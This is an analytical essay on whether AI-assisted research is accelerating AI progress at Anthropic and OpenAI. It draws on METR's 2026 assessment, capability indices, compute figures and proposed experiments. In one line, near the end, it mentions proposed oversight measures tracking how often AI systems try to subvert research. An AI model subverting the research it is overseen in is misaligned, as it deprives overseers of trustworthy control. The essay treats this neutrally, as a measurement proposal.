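The chart of code per engineer covers the longest period, from the second quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2026. The amount of code was flat until the end of 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026, so the growth didn't happen in a single step. Anthropic links the 2025 increase to Claude being able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and the faster growth in 2026 to models working on their own for longer. Growth averaged about 41% a quarter over the six quarters after the end of 2024, and much of it came before Mythos.

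A feedback loop would push the curve in this direction, but adoption could produce the same curve. Engineers went from using Claude for a few per cent of their code to using it for most of their code, and each new agent could do more of the job. Successively larger models and better tools would cause both changes even if none of the extra code improved the next model.

The chart also ends too early to show a plateau after Mythos. Staff were using the model in March 2026, so the chart covers at most a quarter or two after the jump. This makes the second plateau the commentator saw weak evidence on this measure. In the chart of session success, the ceiling on the success rate could itself produce a plateau.

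On the training-code test, the rise from 3x to 52x corresponds to a doubling about every 2.7 months. Anthropic's post gives only those two results, which would fit a single jump, a steady exponential or a loop equally well. Unlike the code count, the test gives every model the same task, so gradual adoption doesn't affect the result. The next-step test also has this advantage, but the interval around its 13-point rise is too wide to establish the shape of a curve.

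Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites scores on a third test, which measures whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. A newer model can be worse at a particular kind of work, so someone who saw only two consecutive scores could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped or that a takeoff was coming.

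The index of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A task counts only once Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, steady improvement could have caused this sharp rise by bringing many of them to that threshold at about the same time. The index also has a ceiling of 100%, so it would eventually flatten even if the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research got stronger.

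Evidence from OpenAI makes it harder to attribute everything to one unusually large Anthropic model. The Next Web quotes Brockman on a "December 2025 inflection", when models went from handling roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks to roughly 80%. That was before Anthropic's staff are known to have used Mythos. OpenAI's spending on agents then rose steeply again from late July 2026. *Inside OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a post by Willison, mentions his guess that staff had just got access to unreleased models such as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's usage also follows the arrival of new models, which fits the exogenous scale view. That pattern still doesn't show whether the models came from more compute or better research.

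Leaving out unreleased models can also make progress look like a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress, but finds that this no longer fits once he adds the internal models from METR's later assessment. His comparison is better evidence against a single jump than anything in Anthropic's June charts. But compute could also have grown faster over the same period, so a steeper trend doesn't by itself show that AI-assisted research is speeding up progress.

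### No sustained doubling

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This criterion is demanding because progress has to become twice as fast and stay that fast, and AI has to be the cause.

The best score on Epoch's public index has risen by about 15 points a year, so doubling that pace would mean about 30 points a year. A model that gained 10 points in four months would match the doubled pace, but a single release wouldn't show that the pace could last. Even if it lasted, measuring AI's contribution would require an estimate of how fast the company would have moved with the same chips and no AI assistance. Frontier progress had already sped up in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so a faster trend isn't enough to show that AI assistance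 caused it.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, which makes its rate of progress hard for outsiders to check. It adapted the index's software and added many internal benchmarks. The combined data cover around 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public set, but few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

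The finding is compatible with a large speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7x. Adding newer internal models raises the estimate to about 1.9x. Part of this apparent rapid climb towards the threshold comes from adding models to the data. The figures also measure the overall rate of progress rather than AI's contribution to it. If progress were 1.7 times as fast and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.35 times as fast.

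Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration already under way. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate the acceleration instead.

Readers can't check that for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He said AI was speeding up the company's research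 but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

### OpenAI's data on real research tasks

OpenAI's chart of agents' success rates on tasks from its researchers should be more informative than a count of code. Naam reads the chart as flat, but OpenAI says success rates generally increased between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Naam contrasts this kind of evidence with benchmark trends under the heading "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027", which refers to METR's time horizons and a forecast of rapid takeoff.

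The two readings may differ less than they seem to, since a modest rise can look flat beside a benchmark curve that doubles every few months. How OpenAI built the chart also limits what either side can conclude. An AI classifier grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and points with fewer than 50 sessions or users. Time is only a rough measure of difficulty, and researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, so success within a group could stay level even if the agents had become more capable.

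A flat line would also count against the simple version of the exogenous scale view. OpenAI's available compute grew significantly over the period, so if capability follows compute, agents should have improved. The measure may be too coarse to show an improvement from either source. It also ends in July, so it covers little or no work by the models that Willison thinks caused the later surge in use.

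In August 2026, OpenAI limited experiments with Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, which incidentally gave a more direct view of how it uses compute. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the spare chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. By these figures, total allocation across these workloads fell by only about 2%.

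Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, which fits the view that a shortage of chips limits research more than a shortage of ideas. This is better evidence of a compute bottleneck than the code counts are. But the evidence covers only one week of one kind of training, and OpenAI measured only how busy the chips were, so the replacement experiments may have been less useful than the ones they replaced.

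## Capability trends, and METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI-assisted research brings better models sooner, capability scores should eventually rise faster. Their rise has sped up at least twice. The best score on Epoch's public index began rising faster in 2024, too early for AI assistance to be a likely cause. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and thinks AI is now the main reason for the faster improvement.

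### What sped up in 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Claude Code didn't appear until February 2025, ten months after the change. Programmers already had chatbots and autocomplete, but METR's first trial found that even the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. It's hard to believe that weaker tools had nearly doubled the pace of the whole field a year earlier. Code per engineer at Anthropic was also flat until the end of 2024.

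Reasoning models are a better explanation. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper, and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration was apparently due to reasoning models. Exponential growth in the time horizon would make its logarithm a straight line, so acceleration in the logarithm would mean that the time horizon grew faster than exponentially.

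Reasoning models gave laboratories two new ways to use compute, reinforcement learning and longer answers, and both used little at first. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and barely change the total. Capability can therefore improve faster for a while even if training compute grows no faster than before. But the company can do this only once, because a second tenfold increase would take all of its training compute.

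The dates don't fit perfectly, because OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the change that Epoch found. Epoch's date comes from fitting lines to scattered points, so it could easily be off by a few months. The error would have to be much larger for coding agents to have started the acceleration.

An overall trend can also speed up when no single company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Growth in the best ECI score, which may come from any company, can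 speed up in a similar way. If a fast-improving company overtakes a slower-improving leader, the trend gets steeper at that point although neither company has changed its pace.

### Could AI be holding the rate up?

The best public ECI score has risen fairly steadily since 2024. If AI assistance strongly sped up research, the score should have risen faster as coding agents spread through the labs in 2025 and 2026. So far it hasn't, which counts somewhat against the feedback loop view.

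The reply is that progress would have slowed without AI's help, because ideas get harder to find and the boost from reinforcement learning should fade as that training takes up more of the compute. For the second reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Suppose the methods in use before 2024 still add 8 points a year and reasoning training adds 7, a split invented for illustration. If the gain from reasoning training then halves, AI assistance could add 3.5 points and keep the total at 15. The curve would look the same as if reasoning training had kept adding 7 points and AI assistance had added none.

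This reply is reasonable, but its supporters can explain any steady trend this way by assuming the right amount of slowdown in other sources of progress. They need separate evidence that those sources were slowing, such as the share of compute that laboratories already use for reinforcement learning, which the laboratories don't publish.

### Why time horizons can't settle it

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The new doubling time was 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but only 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year).

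The recent rate depends a lot on when the measurement starts. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year, while *METR Time Horizons* puts current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. These figures all show an acceleration, but it began around the time that reasoning models arrived, so those models are a rival explanation for it, as they are for the acceleration of the ECI.

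A further speed-up from AI assistance would have to show up in models from 2026, which METR can't measure well because it considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The horizon had grown by less than half a doubling if the true value was 16 hours, but had doubled twice if it was 48.

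METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. This matters much less, because at 89 days per doubling, a 20% reduction sets the trend back only about a month.

### What METR examined

Public scores don't cover unreleased models or the resources used to build them. METR had access to both at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR but didn't pay it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, although the AI companies it evaluates have given it access to models and free tokens.

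In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected, among other things, that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI had fully automated it.

In its post on the assessment, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
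- past gains in algorithmic efficiency, for both pretraining and reinforcement learning
- the compute used for different kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- spending on inference for AI agents
- code counts and staff surveys

METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff, though not on the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other data because it was sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for the project. METR reached its own conclusions but relied on Anthropic for much of the material.

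The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The main public estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

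METR's overall judgement is more cautious than that interval. It thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR reports disagreement within the team, though most people who worked on the project accept the estimate.

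Anthropic's reported doubling in pace is relative to an average over 19 months, although news reports often describe the baseline as "a year earlier". That period starts just before the change Epoch found in the public index. If Anthropic's models followed the general trend, the new doubling comes on top of the acceleration of 2024, and the original switch to reasoning models can't explain it.

The public index showed no such doubling. Unreleased models may account for some of the difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. Anthropic may also have been catching up. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so if Anthropic had been well behind in 2025, it could have doubled its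 own pace without speeding up the frontier. The two indices also use different benchmarks.

METR's estimate could also be too high for another reason. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. This concern is serious because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers. An index made of such tasks would rise quickly if a company put more effort into that kind of training, even if its models were improving more slowly at other tasks.

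The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate were 25% higher than that, the acceleration would fall from 1.9x to about 1.5x.

But the estimate may be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

### Compute, and AI's share of the increase

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute grew as fast as before, it still contributed about as much progress as before, and something else caused the additional progress.

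The public finding doesn't exclude every explanation based on compute. Anthropic could have moved chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the total, or increased the compute for experiments, which would help researchers find better methods even without AI. METR was in a better position than readers to look for such a shift because it had separate figures for different kinds of training.

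METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI's share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions still less important.

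If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8 times the old rate. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one instead of 2, so removing AI would slow progress by 40%. The table repeats this calculation for other values. Its last two columns show the rate if AI's contribution were the only change.

| Overall pace compared with before | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused half of it |
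| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 1.5x | 1.4x | 1.25x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

The calculation is approximate because the 1.9x is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the end of that year. AI's average contribution over the year was presumably smaller.

On the strong exogenous scale view, AI's work inside the laboratory adds almost nothing, so both of the last two columns should be close to 1.0x. METR's central estimates clearly contradict that, and even in the top row AI contributes enough to matter to a company. But the contradiction depends on METR being right to give AI most of the credit. The finding about training compute shows only that something other than faster-growing training compute was responsible, which could be better work by human researchers. METR's detailed reasons for crediting AI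 are redacted.

### The uplift this would take

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more.

Cotra reasons that researchers can improve only algorithmic efficiency, which is one part of effective compute. If training compute used to supply half of all progress and still supplies the same amount, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for total progress to double. If compute supplied a third, the factor is 2.5. (At the 59% share that goes with the lowest estimate of efficiency growth, it would be about 3.4.) She settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

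Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas form in which labour and experiments count about equally, so the uplift to labour must be the square of the speed-up in efficiency, which gives 4x to 9x. She raises her estimate for today to about 10x because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is a bigger gain than having ten times as many staff, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

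Cotra's estimate of 10x is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Cotra also says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10x.

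Her correction for ideas getting harder to find may be too small. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, growth in staff and chips triples research effort each year, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at its old rate. If efficiency instead grows 2.5 times as fast, the laboratory makes 15 months of ordinary progress in six months. Research effort would normally grow about 3.9-fold over those 15 months, but staff and chips increase it only 1.7-fold in six. AI therefore has to multiply research effort by 2.3 just to keep the old pace, and by a further 2.5 to keep the new one.

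| Time at the faster pace | Increase in research effort needed from AI | Labour uplift needed if labour counts for half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2.5x | 6x |
| After 6 months | 5.7x | 32x |
| After 12 months | 13x | 169x |

On these assumptions, which also ignore duplicated work, a 12x uplift would support the faster pace for only two or three months. If labour made up all of research effort, the same uplift would support it for almost a year. So either labour makes up more than half of research effort, or AI has also made experiments more productive, or other factors still cause much of the acceleration.

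If labour and compute were strong complements, METR's conclusion would be even harder to explain. If ρ were −1, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort, so it could never make efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about AI's role, compute for experiments limits research less than the most pessimistic estimates suggest, unless Anthropic also greatly increased that compute or got more out of each experiment.

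### A doubled pace without self-sustaining acceleration

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still keep progress at the new, faster pace, as long as staff and chips continue to grow. This is true even if AI has to supply more and more research effort to hold that pace.

Suppose staff and chips alone would raise efficiency by 1% over some period. The better AI that results does research that adds another p per cent, that gain leads to a further p² per cent, and so on. If p is below 1, the total is

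1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

With p at 0.6, efficiency grows 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop, and with p at about 0.67 it grows three times as fast. In both cases, each round of the loop adds less than the one before. If staff and chips stopped growing, the growth rate would fall. Self-sustaining acceleration requires p above 1, where the sum has no limit.

Here p is the product that Cunningham and colleagues compare with their threshold. By their figures it is about 0.56, which would eventually make efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast. If training compute supplied half of earlier progress, overall progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as before, close to the 1.8x that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution. The match may be a coincidence, because the calibration uses a staff survey that probably overstates the uplift, and a loop of that strength would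 take time to have its full effect. A somewhat weaker loop could also produce this speedup, since larger training runs improve the AI systems doing the research too. Still, the calculation shows that AI could nearly double the pace of a company's progress with a loop well below the threshold.

METR's result is also compatible with a one-off speed-up, at least for a while. It compares one slower period with one faster period, which isn't enough to tell whether the pace will keep changing.

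METR thinks there is a significant risk of even faster progress, because it saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Even if METR is right, p would remain unknown, because progress could continue at p = 0.6 or at p = 1.2, with very different consequences.

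### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's September system card found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR reached a seemingly opposite conclusion two months later, but much of the difference comes from timing and definitions.

The card came out before Anthropic had finished training Model 4, and METR's estimate includes newer models than the card's. METR also thinks AI's share of the acceleration was smaller at the beginning.

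Whether the criterion is met also depends on its wording. If AI alone has to double the pace, METR's central figures fall just short, at 1.8x. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25x for AI alone to double it.

Cotra describes a looser test in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Under this wording, AI doesn't have to account for the entire doubling. Anthropic stated in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

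That is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but the data don't establish it. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below 2. The policy also refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared recent progress with an average. If Anthropic had improved faster than average for part of the earlier period, the threshold would be higher.

METR and Anthropic disagree about whether the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

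Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he also stressed METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and acknowledged that METR thinks development could by default speed up further.

### How people reacted

The result surprised METR, whose researchers had thought a large acceleration unlikely. They reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so one would require some other input to increase a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. These doubts make it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it expected one, but errors in the data that Anthropic chose to share could still have affected the result.

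Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing for months. He praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment but wanted fewer redactions. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone outside METR and Anthropic see the full report.

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

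These forecasts go well beyond what METR measured. Cotra says hers depends on compounding, but the assessment doesn't show that the acceleration compounds. Todd's depends on an index that can rise steeply without research speeding up. The assessment also covers only Anthropic. If AI doubled Anthropic's pace, laboratories with similar models and agents should be speeding up too, but no outside group has published a comparable examination of OpenAI or Google.

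## Measurements that would separate the two views

Data from a second company would be most useful where the two views lead to different predictions. Under both views, frontier models should keep improving while companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers. The table below lists situations where the predictions differ, using the milder form of the exogenous scale view, in which research matters but AI doesn't speed it up.

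| Situation | Exogenous scale view | Feedback loop view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute starts to grow more slowly | Progress slows by at least as much as compute's contribution falls | Faster efficiency gains make up part or all of the loss |
| Researchers keep building models with the same amount of compute | Yearly gains stay level or shrink, however good the AI tools get | Yearly gains grow as the tools improve |
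| Capability jumps | Jumps follow new clusters | Some jumps follow new AI tools, after the time it takes to train another model |
| Two laboratories have similar compute, but one has a much better internal model | Both improve at about the same rate | The one with the better internal model pulls ahead |

It is hard to tell from dates whether a jump in progress came from more compute or from AI-assisted research, because a new cluster usually produces a new model, which staff then use as a research tool. The cluster and the tool arrive within months of each other. Cases where only one of them arrives are more useful. Anthropic's use of the Colossus data centre might be one, because renting an existing site adds chips without adding a research tool.

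Even a jump that comes right after a new cluster could owe a lot to AI. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only once there is enough training compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute are both 10, and capability is 100. AI researchers then raise algorithmic efficiency to 40, but capability stays at 100 because compute is still 10. When a new cluster doubles compute to 20, capability rises to 400. With the old algorithms, the same cluster would have raised it only to 200. Someone who looked only at the dates would attribute the whole increase to the cluster.

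Comparisons between companies are confounded because a company with a better internal model probably also has better researchers or methods, which would keep it ahead even if the model did nothing for research. Competitors also copy what they can, which narrows the gap. The comparison would be more convincing if a company lost the use of its best model for a reason unrelated to its research.

### If growth in training compute slows

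The prediction about slower compute growth is the easiest to put into numbers. In this illustration, growth in training compute slows from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. Some slowdown is likely eventually, because training compute can't keep growing faster than the world's AI computing capacity, which grows less than fivefold a year.

With the slope of 6.5 ECI points from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, compute's contribution falls from about 10.5 points a year to 5.2. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so efficiency contributes 4.5 points when compute contributes 10.5. The last column repeats the calculation with the shallower slope of 4.6 from the Llama comparisons.

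| Growth rate of efficiency after the slowdown | Efficiency's contribution | Total points a year | Total with a slope of 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by half, along with compute | 2.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Holds steady | 4.5 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Doubles | 9.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 |

Whitfill and colleagues would expect the top row, because in their model algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. In the middle row, research continues at its old pace without help from extra chips or from AI. In the bottom row, AI doubles the rate at which efficiency improves, and the total hardly changes, so a strong feedback loop could look like an unbroken trend. Efficiency would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of twofold to keep the total at exactly 15 points.

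With the shallower slope, the same doubling would push progress well above its old pace. Anyone using a slowdown as a test should therefore settle on a slope beforehand, so that neither side can choose the one that suits it.

The top two rows would be hard to tell apart at first. With a slope of 6.5, they differ by only about two points after a year, roughly twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Efficiency growth would also take time to fall after compute growth did. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes a matter of months, and laboratories then need time to train and release the resulting models. Progress would therefore probably look better in the first year of a slowdown than in later years.

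The usefulness of this test also depends on why growth in compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that growth in research staff would slow with it. If investors lost interest, for example, a laboratory would have less money for researchers and for running agents as well as for chips. A fall in progress would then be weak evidence about the effect of compute alone. A shortage of electricity would be a better test, because the company could still afford to hire.

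A result in the top row would be strong evidence against the idea that AI labour can make up for missing compute. It wouldn't prove that AI contributes nothing, since agents need chips to run and might have too few.

### Experiments that wouldn't have to wait

OpenAI forecast that its compute would grow at about the historical rate until 2028, so it may be years before a slowdown in compute growth can separate the two views. Laboratories and outside researchers could run several studies before then.

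| Study | What it would identify | Cost | Main confounder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give teams a new model at randomly chosen dates | How much research a more capable model adds | Slower work in the teams that wait | Teams share code and ideas |
| Give teams random amounts of AI labour and experimental compute | Whether one can replace the other | High | Today's agents can do only part of a researcher's job |
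| Give researchers random compute budgets | How much a lack of compute limits discoveries | Moderate if they use small models | Ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones |
| Measure efficiency gains at several scales | Whether the gains depend on large training runs | Low for small models, very high at the frontier | Researchers may have tuned newer methods more carefully |
| Ask managers what they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both | Whether one can replace the other, in the managers' opinion | A few hours | Managers have to guess |

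Most existing trials compare people who use AI with people who don't. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability, because the threshold depends on how much each additional ECI point helps. A laboratory could run one at every release by giving some teams the new model a few weeks before others.

A trial like this would need many teams if the models were close in capability. Suppose the standard deviation of output across comparable teams is half the average (an invented figure). Detecting a 15% difference, the threshold for a one-point improvement, would take roughly 180 teams in each group. Few laboratories have that many comparable teams. If the models were five points apart, the threshold would be a doubling of output, and a handful of teams could be enough. But five points is about four months of progress at the frontier, and staff may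 refuse to work with a model that old. METR's second trial of coding tools lost developers for much the same reason.

Sharing improvements between teams would also shrink the measured effect. If one team uses the new model to speed up the company's training code, the teams without the model benefit too. And a team can produce more research without speeding up development of the next model.

The most direct test of whether research labour can substitute for experimental compute would be to vary both at random. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. A laboratory can change a team's budget for AI agents overnight, whereas hiring takes months. The budget would have to change by far more than a factor of two, because small increases in labour have similar effects whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes.

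The survey of managers is the cheapest option. Asking about all three cases (doubling researchers, doubling compute, and doubling both) allows a simple check for substitution that isn't in the paper. In the constant-elasticity formula, if ρ is 0, the gain from doubling researchers times the gain from doubling compute equals the gain from doubling both. The product is smaller for complements and larger for substitutes. For example, answers of 1.3x, 1.4x and 2x imply complements, since 1.3 × 1.4 is 1.82, while answers of 1.4x, 1.45x and 2x imply substitutes, since the product is 2.03. Very few people could judge their own team's prospects that finely, but the survey could still reveal a severe bottleneck, for instance if managers said that doubling researchers would achieve almost nothing.

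Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that experiments are needed because existing statistics are too poor to settle the question. They propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. They would also test how well methods found in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done something close to the data experiment, though only with small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so almost no one except the frontier AI companies could do it.

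Efficiency estimates at several scales would show how much efficiency gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency has grown about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, that is a gain of about 8x for small models and nearly 100x for large ones, so testing only one size would give a badly misleading answer for the other.

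A laboratory could use small models to check the prediction about fixed compute. Every few months, it would train a model with the same number of FLOP, using its best current methods, and record how much the result had improved. If the gains grew as its agents got better, larger training runs couldn't be the direct cause. The laboratory would have to forbid distillation, because a distilled model benefits from the compute used to train a larger one, and keep the number of people working on small models roughly constant. Even then, some of the improvements might come from experiments that used much more compute than the test.

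Measuring gains at small scale would cost little compared with a frontier run, and it would be more direct evidence than any count of merged code. But laboratories mostly look for methods that help large models, so gains at small scale could stay flat even while AI was speeding up that research.

### What companies could publish

Some of the missing evidence already exists in company records. Cunningham and colleagues list three main unknowns: how fast efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how they divide R&D spending among inputs, and how much models contribute to research, for example the share of technical advances that AI produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Six mainly concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to subvert research. Most of the others relate to the pace of progress or to how much of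 the work AI does.

| Data | Who asked for it | What companies have published | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used to train recent models, including post-training | Cunningham and colleagues | Almost nothing | Figures for individual models since 2024 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Both groups | Anthropic's slide without numbers | The numbers, preferably at several scales |
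| Compute or spending on experiments, training and internal inference | Both groups | Anthropic's total compute costs, and OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share used for coding inference | The shares themselves |
| How researchers divide their time | Chan and colleagues | The running time of OpenAI's agents | Human hours spent on each activity |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Both groups | Anthropic's survey and informal polls | The same questions at regular intervals |
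| AI's share of technical advances | Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads | Who or what deserves credit for particular advances |

METR saw some of the missing figures during its assessment of Anthropic, but readers can't.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask for staff numbers by role and seniority, spending on data, and tests of agents on real training problems. The tests would compare what agents, people, and the two working together achieve for the same money. They also want interviews in which staff explain what AI does badly. These interviews would cost very little.

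A company that won't reveal its spending shares could publish the growth of its total R&D spending and an index of the prices it pays. Dividing the spending growth by the change in the index gives the growth of research effort. If spending tripled while prices fell by 20%, for example, effort would have grown 3.75-fold. The company would have to build its own index, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't, and no existing index would be suitable.

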